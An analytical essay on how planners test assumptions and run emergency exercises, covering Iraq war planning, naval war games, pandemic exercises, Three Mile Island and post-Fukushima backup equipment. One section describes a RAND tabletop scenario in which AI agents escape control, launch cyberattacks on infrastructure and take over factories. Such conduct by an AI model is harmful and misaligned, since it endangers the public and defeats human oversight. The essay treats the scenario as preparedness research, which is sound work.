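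Planners sometimes leave a doubtful assumption unstated because preparing for its failure would be expensive. A planner who wrote that the Iraqi police might vanish would have been arguing for a much larger army. When General Eric Shinseki publicly estimated that the occupation of Iraq would need several hundred thousand soldiers, the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told Congress that the figure was "wildly off the mark" and that he found it hard to imagine keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war. After that, officers who agreed with Shinseki had little reason to say so in writing.

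A second reason is that hedging sends a signal. Dewar and colleagues compare it to backing away from a wild animal to get a head start, which may provoke an attack that holding your ground might have prevented. In 2002, while Bush sought support at the United Nations, the Pentagon was preparing for war and gave the office handling the extra work a deliberately vague name, the Office of Special Plans. Visible preparations for a long occupation would have been awkward for a government that was still presenting war as avoidable and expected its troops to be greeted as liberators.

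The method works best when outsiders look for ways an assumption could fail. Secrecy, however, kept most of them from seeing the plan. CENTCOM's slides describe the planning as "limited to a very small group", and at the ground headquarters only one officer below the rank of general had access to the main plan until October 2002.

Some assumptions were also nobody's responsibility. Franks thought Washington should worry about what came after the war while he fought it. Officials from every agency involved in the reconstruction met in February 2003 but did not settle who would provide security. Meanwhile the plan kept changing, and staff who keep rewriting a plan have little time to question its assumptions. According to Middle East Quarterly's review of a study of the planning by Gregory Hooker, CENTCOM had to prepare three separate plans in two years, and the Pentagon's repeated interventions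 pushed planners toward "increasingly unrealistic assumptions".

Leaders can hold on to an assumption long after events have contradicted it. For years American commanders in Iraq believed that the presence of foreign troops caused most of the violence, so they kept handing responsibility to Iraqi forces. Many Sunni Muslims saw those forces as partisans of the rival Shia militias. After the bombing of a mosque in Samarra in February 2006, the commanders recognised that Iraqis were fighting one another for power, yet they kept the policy.

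Written signposts can help here because they settle in advance what evidence would count against an assumption. The ground headquarters' staff raised their doubts once, in February 2003, and would have had to contradict their commander to raise them again. If he had agreed then that missing police in the first captured towns would reopen the question, a junior officer could have raised it again by reporting how many police were missing.

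## Rehearsing the plan

The Desert Crossing game exposed weaknesses in American thinking about Iraq four years before the invasion, but the invasion plan hardly changed. So a rehearsal can expose problems and still make no difference. It helps to judge an exercise by whether it found the problem that mattered in the real event and whether anybody fixed it in time.

### What each type of exercise can expose

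*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, a study of how earlier rehearsals affected the response to a terrorist attack, divides exercises into two broad groups. In discussion-based exercises, people describe what they would do, and in operations-based exercises, they carry out those actions. The table lists the common types in each group.

| Type | What people do | What it can expose | What it tends to miss |
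|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise (discussion) | Talk through a scenario, with a facilitator adding complications | Unclear roles, missing plans, disputes over who decides | Whether the equipment works and how long tasks take |
| War game (discussion) | Opposing teams make moves and answer each other's | Moves by an opponent that the planners had not considered | Whatever the rules and umpires get wrong |
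| Drill (operations) | Practise one task, such as starting a generator | Faulty equipment, untrained staff | How the task fits with the rest of the response |
| Functional exercise (operations) | Run the real command centre while the events outside it are simulated | Overload, poor communication between organisations | Shortages of people and equipment in the field |
| Full-scale exercise (operations) | Deploy crews, vehicles and equipment | Practical problems across the whole response | Emergencies that last for weeks, because cost limits the exercise to a few days |

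A tabletop exercise is cheap, so organisations usually hold one before they try anything more complicated, but it can't uncover every problem. In the hospital example, the engineers discovered that the pharmacy's refrigerators were on the wrong circuit only when they ran the building on its generators. But that test would not have revealed that two managers each expected the other to postpone the operations.

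An exercise built on the plan's own scenario will repeat that scenario's mistakes, as the hospital's drills did. Participants also know that an emergency is under way, and usually which one, so they skip the stage of a real event when people argue about what is happening. Designers can restore some of that uncertainty by hiding the cause or letting an opposing team choose its own moves.

### Games against Japan

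Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played well over a hundred war games against Japan, using model ships on a gridded floor. Umpires determined the damage with tables and dice. In the 1920s many officers expected the fleet to steam straight across the Pacific, relieve the Philippines and win one great battle. In the games, the fleet tended to arrive damaged and short of fuel, with no base for repairs. By the mid-1930s the navy planned to advance in stages, seizing islands and building bases on the way, which is roughly how it fought from 1942. Planners could also have reached that conclusion by studying maps and fuel requirements, so the games deserve only part of the credit.

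The lessons spread because the players went on to run the navy. Joseph Reeves, who had headed the college's tactics department, took command of the aircraft on the navy's first carrier in 1925. The games had suggested that the side with more planes in the air at once would win, so he made his crews launch and land planes much faster. The ship had about a dozen aircraft when he arrived and around forty a few years later.

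Chester Nimitz, who studied at the Naval War College in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the Second World War, told the college in the 1960s that officers had played the war so often, and in so many ways, that nothing in it surprised them, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics" near the end. He overstated what the games had anticipated. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the navy, as did Japan's skill at night fighting and the range of its torpedoes, which helped to sink four Allied cruisers off Savo Island in August 1942. Nimitz was also speaking some twenty years later, to the institution that had trained him. But he did identify what was unusual about the games, which different people played repeatedly for two decades, with variations, and could lose.

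### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops. It involved about 13,500 people and cost around $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that American forces could not intercept them. He expected an American attack, so he struck first with a large salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats, which sank 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

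The organisers restored the ships and continued. They also told Van Riper's side to switch on its air-defence radars where American forces could destroy them, and forbade it to fire on some of the approaching aircraft. He gave up his command in protest.

The organisers had good reasons to refloat the fleet. General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that if the exercise had stopped after one day, the troops would have had nothing to do for the remaining 13. The simulation had also placed the ships closer to shore than a real fleet might have sailed, and armies routinely reset losses in training. But these reasons do not justify the restrictions that followed. The exercise was meant to test new ideas about warfare as well as to train troops, and once the opposing side could no longer win, an American victory was no evidence for those ideas. The command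 in charge conceded in its after-action report that the constraints had ended up scripting the outcome.

The rehearsal had revealed a serious problem early, and the organisers could have spent a few days of the simulation running the same attack against a better-defended fleet. Organisers are less likely to waste such a result if they decide beforehand what to do when the opposing side wins quickly.

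### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, FEMA and the state of Louisiana brought about 300 officials to Baton Rouge to plan for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow category 3 hurricane pushed water over the levees, flooded New Orleans at least ten feet deep and killed over 60,000 people. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about four-fifths of the city. Katrina killed far fewer people, between about 1,400 and 1,800 depending on the count, partly because around a million had left the area in time.

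The scenario was close to the real event, and the participants identified the most important problem, moving people who had no car, but did not solve it. Under their draft plan, rescuers would drop people at the nearest dry ground, called a "lily pad", and go back for more. Buses would then take the people on to shelters, but the planners did not settle where the buses would come from. When Katrina came, rescuers used the lily pads and saved many lives. The buses arrived late, and thousands of people waited for days on highway overpasses, at the Superdome stadium and at the convention centre.

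Officials had meant to finish the plan in follow-up workshops, but FEMA cancelled some of them because it could not find $15,000 for travel, according to the Senate committee that investigated the response. The planners resumed later but were still working on transport when the storm hit. The state did improve its scheme for turning motorways one-way to speed up evacuation, but it did so in response to traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan in September 2004. Drivers stuck for hours complain to politicians, which creates more pressure for change than a workshop does.

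### Alice, Cygnus and the gap between them

The British government held two large health exercises in 2016, four years before Covid-19. In 2025 it held a much bigger one, Pegasus.

| | Alice, February 2016 | Cygnus, October 2016 | Pegasus, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | MERS, a coronavirus | Influenza | An invented enterovirus |
| Where the scenario begins | Three patients in hospital | Seventh week of a pandemic | First emergence of the disease |
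| Scale | 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts | Up to half the population infected, 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths | A pandemic across the UK |
| Who took part | National health bodies, with Scottish and Welsh observers | More than 950 people from 13 departments, the health services, eight local forums and six prisons | About 6,000 professionals in each phase |

People at Alice asked how South Korea had dealt with its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including developing a MERS test with a plan to scale it up, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. Hallett found that the health department, which was responsible for assigning these actions, never did so. Christopher Wormald, the department's top official, told her inquiry that some had been partly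 carried out. The briefing on South Korea and the quarantine plan were not finished. England's local councils did not learn that Alice had taken place until the autumn of 2022.

The Cygnus report was blunter, saying that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 lessons, one of which was that hospitals' plans to discharge patients early would rely on social care, which could not cope with the extra demand. Ministers discussed pandemic influenza four months later, but the minutes do not mention the report's overall finding. The ministers did ask officials to consider different kinds of pandemic, the benefits of keeping non-essential workers at home, and more radical ways of controlling transmission, but the board set up to follow up Cygnus included none of these in its work plan.

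The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a no-deal Brexit. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Hallett does not accept that Brexit explains this, because the work had already missed its original deadline of early 2018. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told her that the Brexit preparations had made the country "match fit", since the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy. The preparations also improved stocks of critical medicines and officials' knowledge of supply chains. Both accounts may be right, because preparing for one emergency can help with another even as staff neglect the plan written for it.

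If officials had acted on all 22 lessons, Britain would have had more capacity in care homes and mortuaries, but still no national system for testing and tracing. Cygnus started in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic, too late for anyone to practise stopping the virus. Alice covered containment, but of only 50 cases. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had compared the two exercises and asked how to halt a new disease that could cause a pandemic. The risk assessment had the same gap between its two scenarios. The missing measures were already on record, because British exercises since 2003 had repeatedly raised contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment.

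### South Korea's unknown pneumonia

South Korea learned from its 2015 MERS outbreak, which infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterwards the country added isolation beds, built up a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests in an emergency.

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen of South Korea's infectious disease specialists worked through an exercise in which a South Korean family returned from China with an unidentified pneumonia and infected colleagues and hospital staff, Reuters reported the following March. They worked out how to identify and test for an unknown pathogen. South Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020. Lee Sang-won, who led the exercise, called the choice of scenario blind luck but said the exercise had saved a lot of time in developing tests and finding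 cases.

The choice was partly luck, but Lee's team had reasoned that influenza and coronaviruses had caused most of the serious outbreaks of the previous twenty years, and that the country was less ready for a new coronavirus. They also didn't tell participants what the pathogen was, so participants had to practise identifying it. The exercise took place only five weeks before the first case, far too late to build a laboratory network, so it probably helped people use capacity the country already had. If British officials had held the same exercise that December, they would have produced a similar testing procedure but had few laboratories ready to carry it out on a large scale.

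### Exercise Pegasus

Pegasus corrected several faults of the earlier British exercises. Its three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of the disease, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Participants therefore had to try to stop the outbreak before they tried to limit its effects. The fictional virus was an enterovirus, one of a group that usually causes mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local resilience forums, which are partnerships of councils, emergency services and health bodies that respond to emergencies. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* defines a Tier 1 exercise, which Pegasus was, as a national exercise in which ministers take part and the government activates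 its crisis committee.

The published findings are limited so far. The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy in March, uses early findings from Pegasus. The government has promised a full report in winter 2026 and planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer.

Seventeen local forums took part in Solaris, a tabletop exercise held before Pegasus, and complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat peer, said in a January debate that Pegasus had made the forums clearer about their roles but that they lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained (Parallel Parliament, *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate*, 2026). If he is right, part of the benefit may be lost before the full report comes out.

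Pegasus's scenario was also built around a single disease. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticises British plans for dealing with one emergency at a time, when several may happen together or trigger one another. The year that officials lost to Brexit planning is a mild example of such overlap.

### Evidence that exercises improve the response

Case histories like these are easy to pick to suit an argument, so it would help to know how organisations that rehearse compare with those that do not. Researchers know little about this. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of health emergency exercises, which suggest that exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence and help organisations find gaps in their plans. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues,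 2025) cites that review but calls research on performance in real emergencies "underdeveloped". Chambers and colleagues found 15 studies on how to design better exercises. Ten described a single exercise, and only six reported enough detail to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

Most evaluations ask participants what they thought of the exercise. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85 per cent of participants in a pandemic tabletop exercise in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared afterwards. That doesn't show that they were, since British officials might have said the same after Cygnus. Low ratings are more informative. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, a study of exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises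 identified key gaps, which is the main thing a planner wants from them. Some of the countries also said that practising together had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, but nobody measured how they would have responded without it.

Better studies are hard to do because large emergencies are rare and no two are alike. Skryabina and colleagues came closer than most by studying health workers who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in an exercise beforehand felt better prepared. However, this is only a feeling reported after the event, and staff who volunteer for exercises may be more confident to begin with.

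### Whether preparedness scores predicted Covid deaths

Covid-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare preparation with results. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, including whether they have exercised their plans. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both then had some of the highest early death tolls.

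In early studies, countries with higher scores on the index tended to report somewhat more deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found weak positive correlations, of 0.31 and 0.37, between deaths and scores on this index and a World Health Organization assessment. The correlation changed over the pandemic. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) looked at major European Union countries and the UK and found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and death rates early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021, when higher scores went with fewer deaths.

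Reported deaths are a poor measure for this purpose because well-prepared countries also count their dead more completely. Rich countries also have older populations, and old people were far more likely to die of Covid-19. Suppose country A loses 100 people per 100,000 and reports 90, while country B loses 120 and reports 40. A's reported death rate is more than twice B's, although B's actual rate is higher. Now suppose that, under some common standard, we would expect 200 deaths per 100,000 in A's older population and 60 in B's younger one. A then has 100/200 = 0.5 times its expected deaths and B has 120/60 = 2 times, so B did four times as badly.

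*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) made both corrections, using estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) and adjusting for age and national income. Countries with higher scores then had lower mortality. The finding did not hold with two other sets of excess-death estimates, which rely more heavily on reported Covid-19 deaths. Several of the researchers also worked for the organisations that produce the index. The corrections are still sensible, and anyone who continues to cite the early studies against preparedness should explain why reported deaths are the better measure.

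It is harder to say whether preparedness itself saved the lives, since rich, well-governed countries score highly and have other advantages. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. This does not rule out a real effect, which is harder to detect in smaller groups. Of the six parts of the index, only early detection and the general "risk environment" had a clear link with mortality. The response part, where the index counts exercises, contributed little. PHCC, a New Zealand public-health research group, reports that the index strongly predicted lower mortality in countries that are not islands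 but had no meaningful relationship with mortality on islands, which can close their borders more easily.

### The Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published account of an AI exercise. It describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND scenario in the Day After AGI series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, often means a system that matches people at every intellectual task, though the definition is disputed. RAND's researchers expect American policy on such systems to develop mostly through crises, and want the government to think through some of them in advance.

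Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise that required no preparation. Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first half, they learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and that their motive was unknown.

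The players' first difficulty was that the right response depended on who was responsible. They wanted to deter China from moving on Taiwan if it had attacked, but they needed its help to lock down networks quickly if the agents were acting by themselves, and they could hardly do both. Some measures made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

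Players also kept reaching for tools that did not exist, or that they did not know how to use:

- They wanted to shut down particular vulnerable systems without shutting down everything, but had no list of those systems and no arrangement with the companies that make and run them.
- They wanted experts who could quickly examine an AI model and work out where it came from, and noted that most such people work for private companies.
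- They wanted communications that a rogue agent could not have compromised, and backups for finance, food and health care.
- They wanted a channel to China that officials had set up beforehand.
- They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

This is a useful list of questions, and several items, such as a contact in Beijing and an inventory of systems, would be easy to prepare. The list is weaker as evidence about what would work. The scenario specified how far the agents had spread, so the players' judgment that an effective response might be nearly impossible partly reflected that assumption. No one tried to disconnect a real water plant or tested whether the tools on the list would have changed the outcome. RAND planned to give players some of those tools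 in later runs, which would be a better test.

The choice of players matters too. RAND's figures for the four runs add up to 50 places, 17 filled by current or former government officials and 33 by researchers at RAND or elsewhere. One run had only one official. Experts on AI policy may notice different things from the people who would handle a real incident, and a two-hour session with a facilitator is calmer than a real incident would be. Halfway through, an expert also told the players who was responsible, which had been their hardest question. A real government might have to act for weeks without knowing.

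### "Day after" planning at AI companies

The companies that develop AI also hold exercises but publish much less about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

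OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises, and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's description suggests a tabletop exercise. Such an exercise can show that two teams disagree about who may shut a system down, but it can't test whether the shutdown works.

The planning Curi describes is mostly about politics. The executives assume that Democrats would move fast to restrict AI after such an event, that Congress would lack the expertise to respond well, and that a slowdown could hurt a fragile economy. Their main response is to educate members of Congress now to influence the laws that would follow. This is reasonable for a company to plan, and legislators who understand the technology may write better laws, but it would not help a hospital or bank that had just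 lost its systems.

The companies may rehearse the technical side without telling journalists, so Axios's report does not show that they neglect it. Outsiders cannot check, because the companies have not published their scenarios, what went wrong in the exercises or what they changed afterwards. Britain's local councils were in the same position with Exercise Alice for six years. Mark Lloyd, who ran their national association, told Hallett's inquiry that councils would have planned differently if they had known how important quarantine might be.

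## Acting before the cause is known

Exercises usually leave out the hardest part of an emergency, the time before anyone knows what has gone wrong. On 28 March 1979, the operators of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, went more than two hours without knowing. Their written procedures covered a list of accidents, but they mistook a leak for an excess of water and cut back the emergency cooling. The industry then rewrote its procedures so that operators could protect a reactor before they had identified the accident. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, American regulators extended the idea to equipment and made plants keep spare pumps and generators for a loss of power from any cause.

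### A leak that looked like too much water

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, the fuel heats water kept liquid by high pressure. This water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, keeps the pressure steady.

At about 4 am the pumps that fed the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat long after the chain reaction stops. Pressure rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened to let out steam. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape through it. The operators misread several clues that this was happening.

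| Reading | What the operators made of it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The valve's indicator light went out | The valve had closed | The light tracked the electrical signal to the valve, and the valve had not obeyed it |
| The water level in the pressuriser rose | The system held too much water | Steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water up into the pressuriser |
| The pipe beyond the valve was hot | The valve had a small leak, as it had for some time | Steam was pouring through the pipe |
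| Pressure rose in the tank that collects the valve's discharge | They discounted it | The tank was filling with reactor coolant |

Relying on the water level in the pressuriser did the most damage. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), no instrument showed how much water covered the fuel, so operators judged it from that level. Their training had taught them that pressure and level fall together in a leak, and that they must never let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they could lose control of the pressure. Now the pressure was falling while the level rose. Emergency pumps had started automatically, and within five minutes the operators cut them back.

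According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the reactor was losing about 700 gallons of cooling water a minute through the stuck valve and more than 100 through another line, while one pump added 50. The net loss was over 750 gallons (about 2,800 litres) a minute, but the operators were worried that the reactor had too much water.

Steam in the pipes later made the main coolant pumps shake, so the operators switched them off to prevent damage. The water then fell below the top of the fuel. Soon after 6 am, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected that the relief valve was leaking, and the crew stopped the leak by closing a second valve behind it. By then the fuel was overheating, and about half of it eventually melted. The reactor building held in most of the radioactive material. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would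 have been fairly insignificant if the crew had left the emergency pumps running.

In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the emergency water when the pressuriser level rose, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the valve in about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, proposed telling all operators to keep the water flowing until the coolant was well below its boiling point, a rule they could have followed without knowing that a valve was open. The manufacturer had not sent out this advice when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

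### From naming the accident to protecting the reactor

The procedures at Three Mile Island were event-based, meaning each one applied once operators had identified a particular accident. According to the IAEA, operators using emergency procedures check that the automatic protection has worked, diagnose the situation by a set logic to select a procedure, and then carry it out. If they misdiagnose the situation, they may carefully follow the wrong instructions.

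Event-based procedures also work poorly when several faults occur at once. If engineers list 20 possible faults, they need 20 procedures to cover each fault alone and another 190 (20 × 19 / 2) to cover every pair, and the list will still omit some faults.

Symptom-based procedures start from what operators observe, whatever the cause. Many kinds of accident damage a reactor by defeating the same few protections, which engineers call critical safety functions. The reactor maker Westinghouse dates the first revision of its new emergency guidelines to 1983 in *Procedures Development and Maintenance*. Storrick's *Emergency Response Guideline Development* (2007), a Westinghouse report on procedures for a new reactor, lists six functions, shown below in order of priority with what operators usually watch for each.

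| Function | What operators watch | What they try to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subcriticality | Neutron readings | Keep the chain reaction stopped |
| 2. Core cooling | Temperature above the fuel, margin below boiling | Get water to the fuel |
| 3. Heat sink | Water level and flow in the steam generators | Give the heat somewhere to go |
| 4. Integrity | How fast the reactor vessel cools, and at what pressure | Keep cold water under high pressure from cracking the vessel |
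| 5. Containment | Pressure, flooding and radiation in the building | Keep radioactive material inside |
| 6. Inventory | Water level in the pressuriser | Correct an excess or shortage of water |

The pressuriser level, which misled the crew at Three Mile Island, now belongs to the last function on the list, so an operator worried about a full pressuriser has to deal with the fuel first.

The crew has a flowchart for each function, originally on paper, which Westinghouse calls a status tree. It consists of a few yes-or-no questions about instrument readings, and each path through it ends in a colour. Green means that the function is safe, yellow that it is outside its normal range, orange that it is under severe threat, and red that the threat is extreme. A crew member works through the six trees repeatedly during the emergency. If one turns red, the crew stops its current work and starts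 the procedure for restoring that function. It deals with red before orange, and if two trees show the same colour, it starts with the function higher on the list.

Westinghouse also kept event-based procedures. Storrick's list includes one for a loss of coolant and another for isolating a faulty steam generator. Crews still try to identify the accident, because a correct diagnosis means they can recover faster and with less harm to the plant. The status trees do not depend on the diagnosis, so they protect the reactor if it is wrong.

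### One branch, several causes

Storrick lists three procedures for restoring core cooling, one each for "saturated", "degraded" and "inadequate" cooling. Saturated means the water has reached its boiling point at the current pressure. In a typical version, the tree turns red when thermometers just above the fuel read more than about 650 °C. The crew then follows roughly these steps, checking the temperature along the way.

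1. Get water in. The crew checks that the emergency pumps are running, their valves are open and water is flowing. If not, it tries any other pump that can push water in against the pressure.

2. Let steam out of the steam generators while feeding them water. This cools the reactor's own water and lowers its pressure. Once the pressure is low enough, tanks of water under compressed gas empty into the reactor by themselves.

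3. Restart the main coolant pumps, even if conditions are wrong for the pumps, to force whatever steam and water remain through the fuel.

4. Open the relief valves on the pressuriser, so that the pressure drops further and more water can get in.

In the last step, the crew deliberately opens the valve whose failure began the accident at Three Mile Island. Some water escapes through it, but that is worthwhile if the crew can then get more in.

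These steps suit different accidents. After a stuck valve or a small broken pipe, the first step may be enough. If the emergency pumps themselves have failed, the first step does nothing, but the second lets the crew use the water in the tanks. If the whole plant has lost power, the second step still works as long as a steam-driven pump keeps feeding the steam generators. The crew learns which accident it has partly by seeing which steps work.

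At Three Mile Island, the water reached its boiling point about six minutes after the accident began, long before the fuel overheated. This would have turned a modern status tree yellow, which allows operators to act but doesn't require it, so a crew might have put off responding. Today's rules for stopping the emergency pumps would probably have helped more. Operators may now stop them only if the water is safely below boiling, the pressure is steady, the steam generators can remove heat and the pressuriser holds enough water. The 1979 crew would not have met the first two conditions.

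A plant cannot simply copy another's emergency procedures, because their goals transfer between reactors better than their steps do. Storrick reviewed 34 emergency procedures for the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor, to see how they would suit a planned design called IRIS. Fourteen might carry over with small changes, and four were unnecessary. The other 16 had goals that still applied but would need a significantly different approach.

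### How crews perform with the new procedures

Direct comparisons, in which similar crews face the same simulated accident with each kind of procedure, are hard to find. Most reactors switched procedures in the 1980s, when their owners were also improving training, simulators and instruments, so the absence of another American meltdown since then is weak evidence for the new procedures in particular.

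Research on the new procedures mostly concerns how much thinking they leave to operators. Massaiu, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, writes that crews can restore safety functions with less mental effort because they don't have to diagnose the event. But crews still have to judge whether a procedure applies and whether their current path through it is working. A written procedure also stays the same while the plant keeps changing, and records of simulated emergencies show that this mismatch can add to operators' burden.

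An international study published by the NRC tested methods of predicting human error. Teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform set tasks after a steam generator tube had burst, real crews did those tasks in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and independent experts compared the predictions with the results. Many analysts had assumed that crews would follow the procedures strictly. This held to some extent in the standard emergencies that crews regularly practise, but not in versions with extra malfunctions. This matters because symptom-based procedures are meant for unfamiliar combinations of faults. Massaiu has since used extensive observation of crews in simulators to build models of control-room decisions that account for operators' expertise as well as the written guidance.

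*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, the official review most favorable to the reform, was written after Three Mile Island. It found that the new approach could "in theory" produce effective guidelines. But it also warned that different accidents can share symptoms, so operators may be unsure which one they face and respond ineffectively. For example, a burst steam generator tube and a leak inside the reactor building both drain the reactor's water. Water from a burst tube can escape the building, so the crew has to find the damaged generator and seal it off. Adding water keeps the fuel safe in both accidents but also keeps the leak going.

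### Spare pumps for a loss of power from any cause

Procedures like these depend on operators having working equipment. The tsunami at Fukushima left the operators there with very little. In March 2012 the NRC ordered the operators of every American power reactor to prepare for such a loss. The industry responded with FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies".

FLEX planners leave out the question of what caused the damage. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they assume that every reactor on the site has lost its alternating current and its normal means of shedding heat, such as a river or the sea, and that neither will return. The response has three phases:

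- At first the crew relies on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps.
- It then connects portable pumps and generators, which the plant keeps on site. Idaho National Laboratory describes a dedicated building that can withstand external hazards.
- Finally, heavier equipment arrives from centres in Memphis and Phoenix, so that cooling can continue indefinitely. The programme that runs the centres aims to reach any American plant within 24 hours of a call, according to the power company Southern Company (2024).

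*Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, puts the cost of all American post-Fukushima measures at more than $4 billion, or about $40 million per reactor across roughly 100 reactors. FLEX accounts for only part of that. When the NRC later turned its order into a general rule, its *Regulatory Analysis* (2016) estimated an extra one-time cost to industry of only about $94 million, because plants had already done most of the work. A nine-country review reported by S&P Global found a median cost of $46.9 million per reactor for post-Fukushima requirements, and perhaps $640 million in Japan.

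Companies had an incentive to prefer portable equipment because it is much cheaper than rebuilding a plant to resist a larger flood. It was also a sensible choice when nobody knew how large a hazard would be, as with the tsunami that TEPCO's managers had argued over.

### How the spare equipment has fared

FLEX came close to a real test on 10 August 2020, when a windstorm with gusts of perhaps 130 miles an hour damaged all six lines that brought outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The plant's two diesel generators started and kept the reactor safe for about 25 hours until outside power returned, although operators had to bypass a strainer in one generator's cooling water after debris clogged it.

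Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, calculated for the NRC that the events of that day gave the plant about an 8 in 10,000 chance of fuel damage. Without FLEX, the chance would have been about ten times higher. That difference comes from a model, since the diesels worked and nobody connected the portable equipment. After the storm, staff discussed moving some of it into position but decided against it. The storm had also slightly damaged the building where it was stored.

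The calculation depends on how reliable the spare equipment is, and an audit that Hunter cites found that portable diesel generators failed to start 3 to 10 times as often as permanent ones. Hunter used the low end, a factor of three. NRC's *FLEX Equipment Design Control, Maintenance, and Testing* (2020) gives some reasons for the poor record:

- At River Bend in Louisiana, a portable generator stopped a few seconds after starting in a test in September 2019. The plant then tried its other four, and none ran properly without the supplier's help. A contractor had fitted all five with unsuitable control panels. The supplier recommended running them every two to four weeks, but the plant did so every three to six months.
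- In April 2020 the same generator failed again when it had to start a large pump. All five still had factory settings that were wrong for the job, and three could not have run their pumps in an emergency.
- At Clinton in Illinois, staff found in July 2019 that the connections for one generator were reversed. Motors running on it would have turned backwards, which could have damaged the plant's safety equipment.

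River Bend had backups for its backups, but one purchasing mistake affected all five, much as one cold front affected the power stations in Texas. A tabletop exercise cannot find failures of this kind. Operators discovered the wrong settings only when they connected a generator to a real pump.

The equipment has been on alert more often than in use. *US resilience in face of the storm* (World Nuclear News) reports that the programme put its national centres on standby before Hurricane Florence in 2018. Critics doubt that FLEX would cope with a much worse event. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2014) told the NRC that the pumps should work at both high and low reactor pressure, and that plants should store them where one disaster was less likely to destroy them all. It also objected that convenient assumptions had limited the plans to events "barely beyond" the design basis. One assumption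 was that operators would switch a pump to another water source in time to prevent an overflow. Even when a plan ignores the cause of an accident, it can rest on assumptions about what survives.

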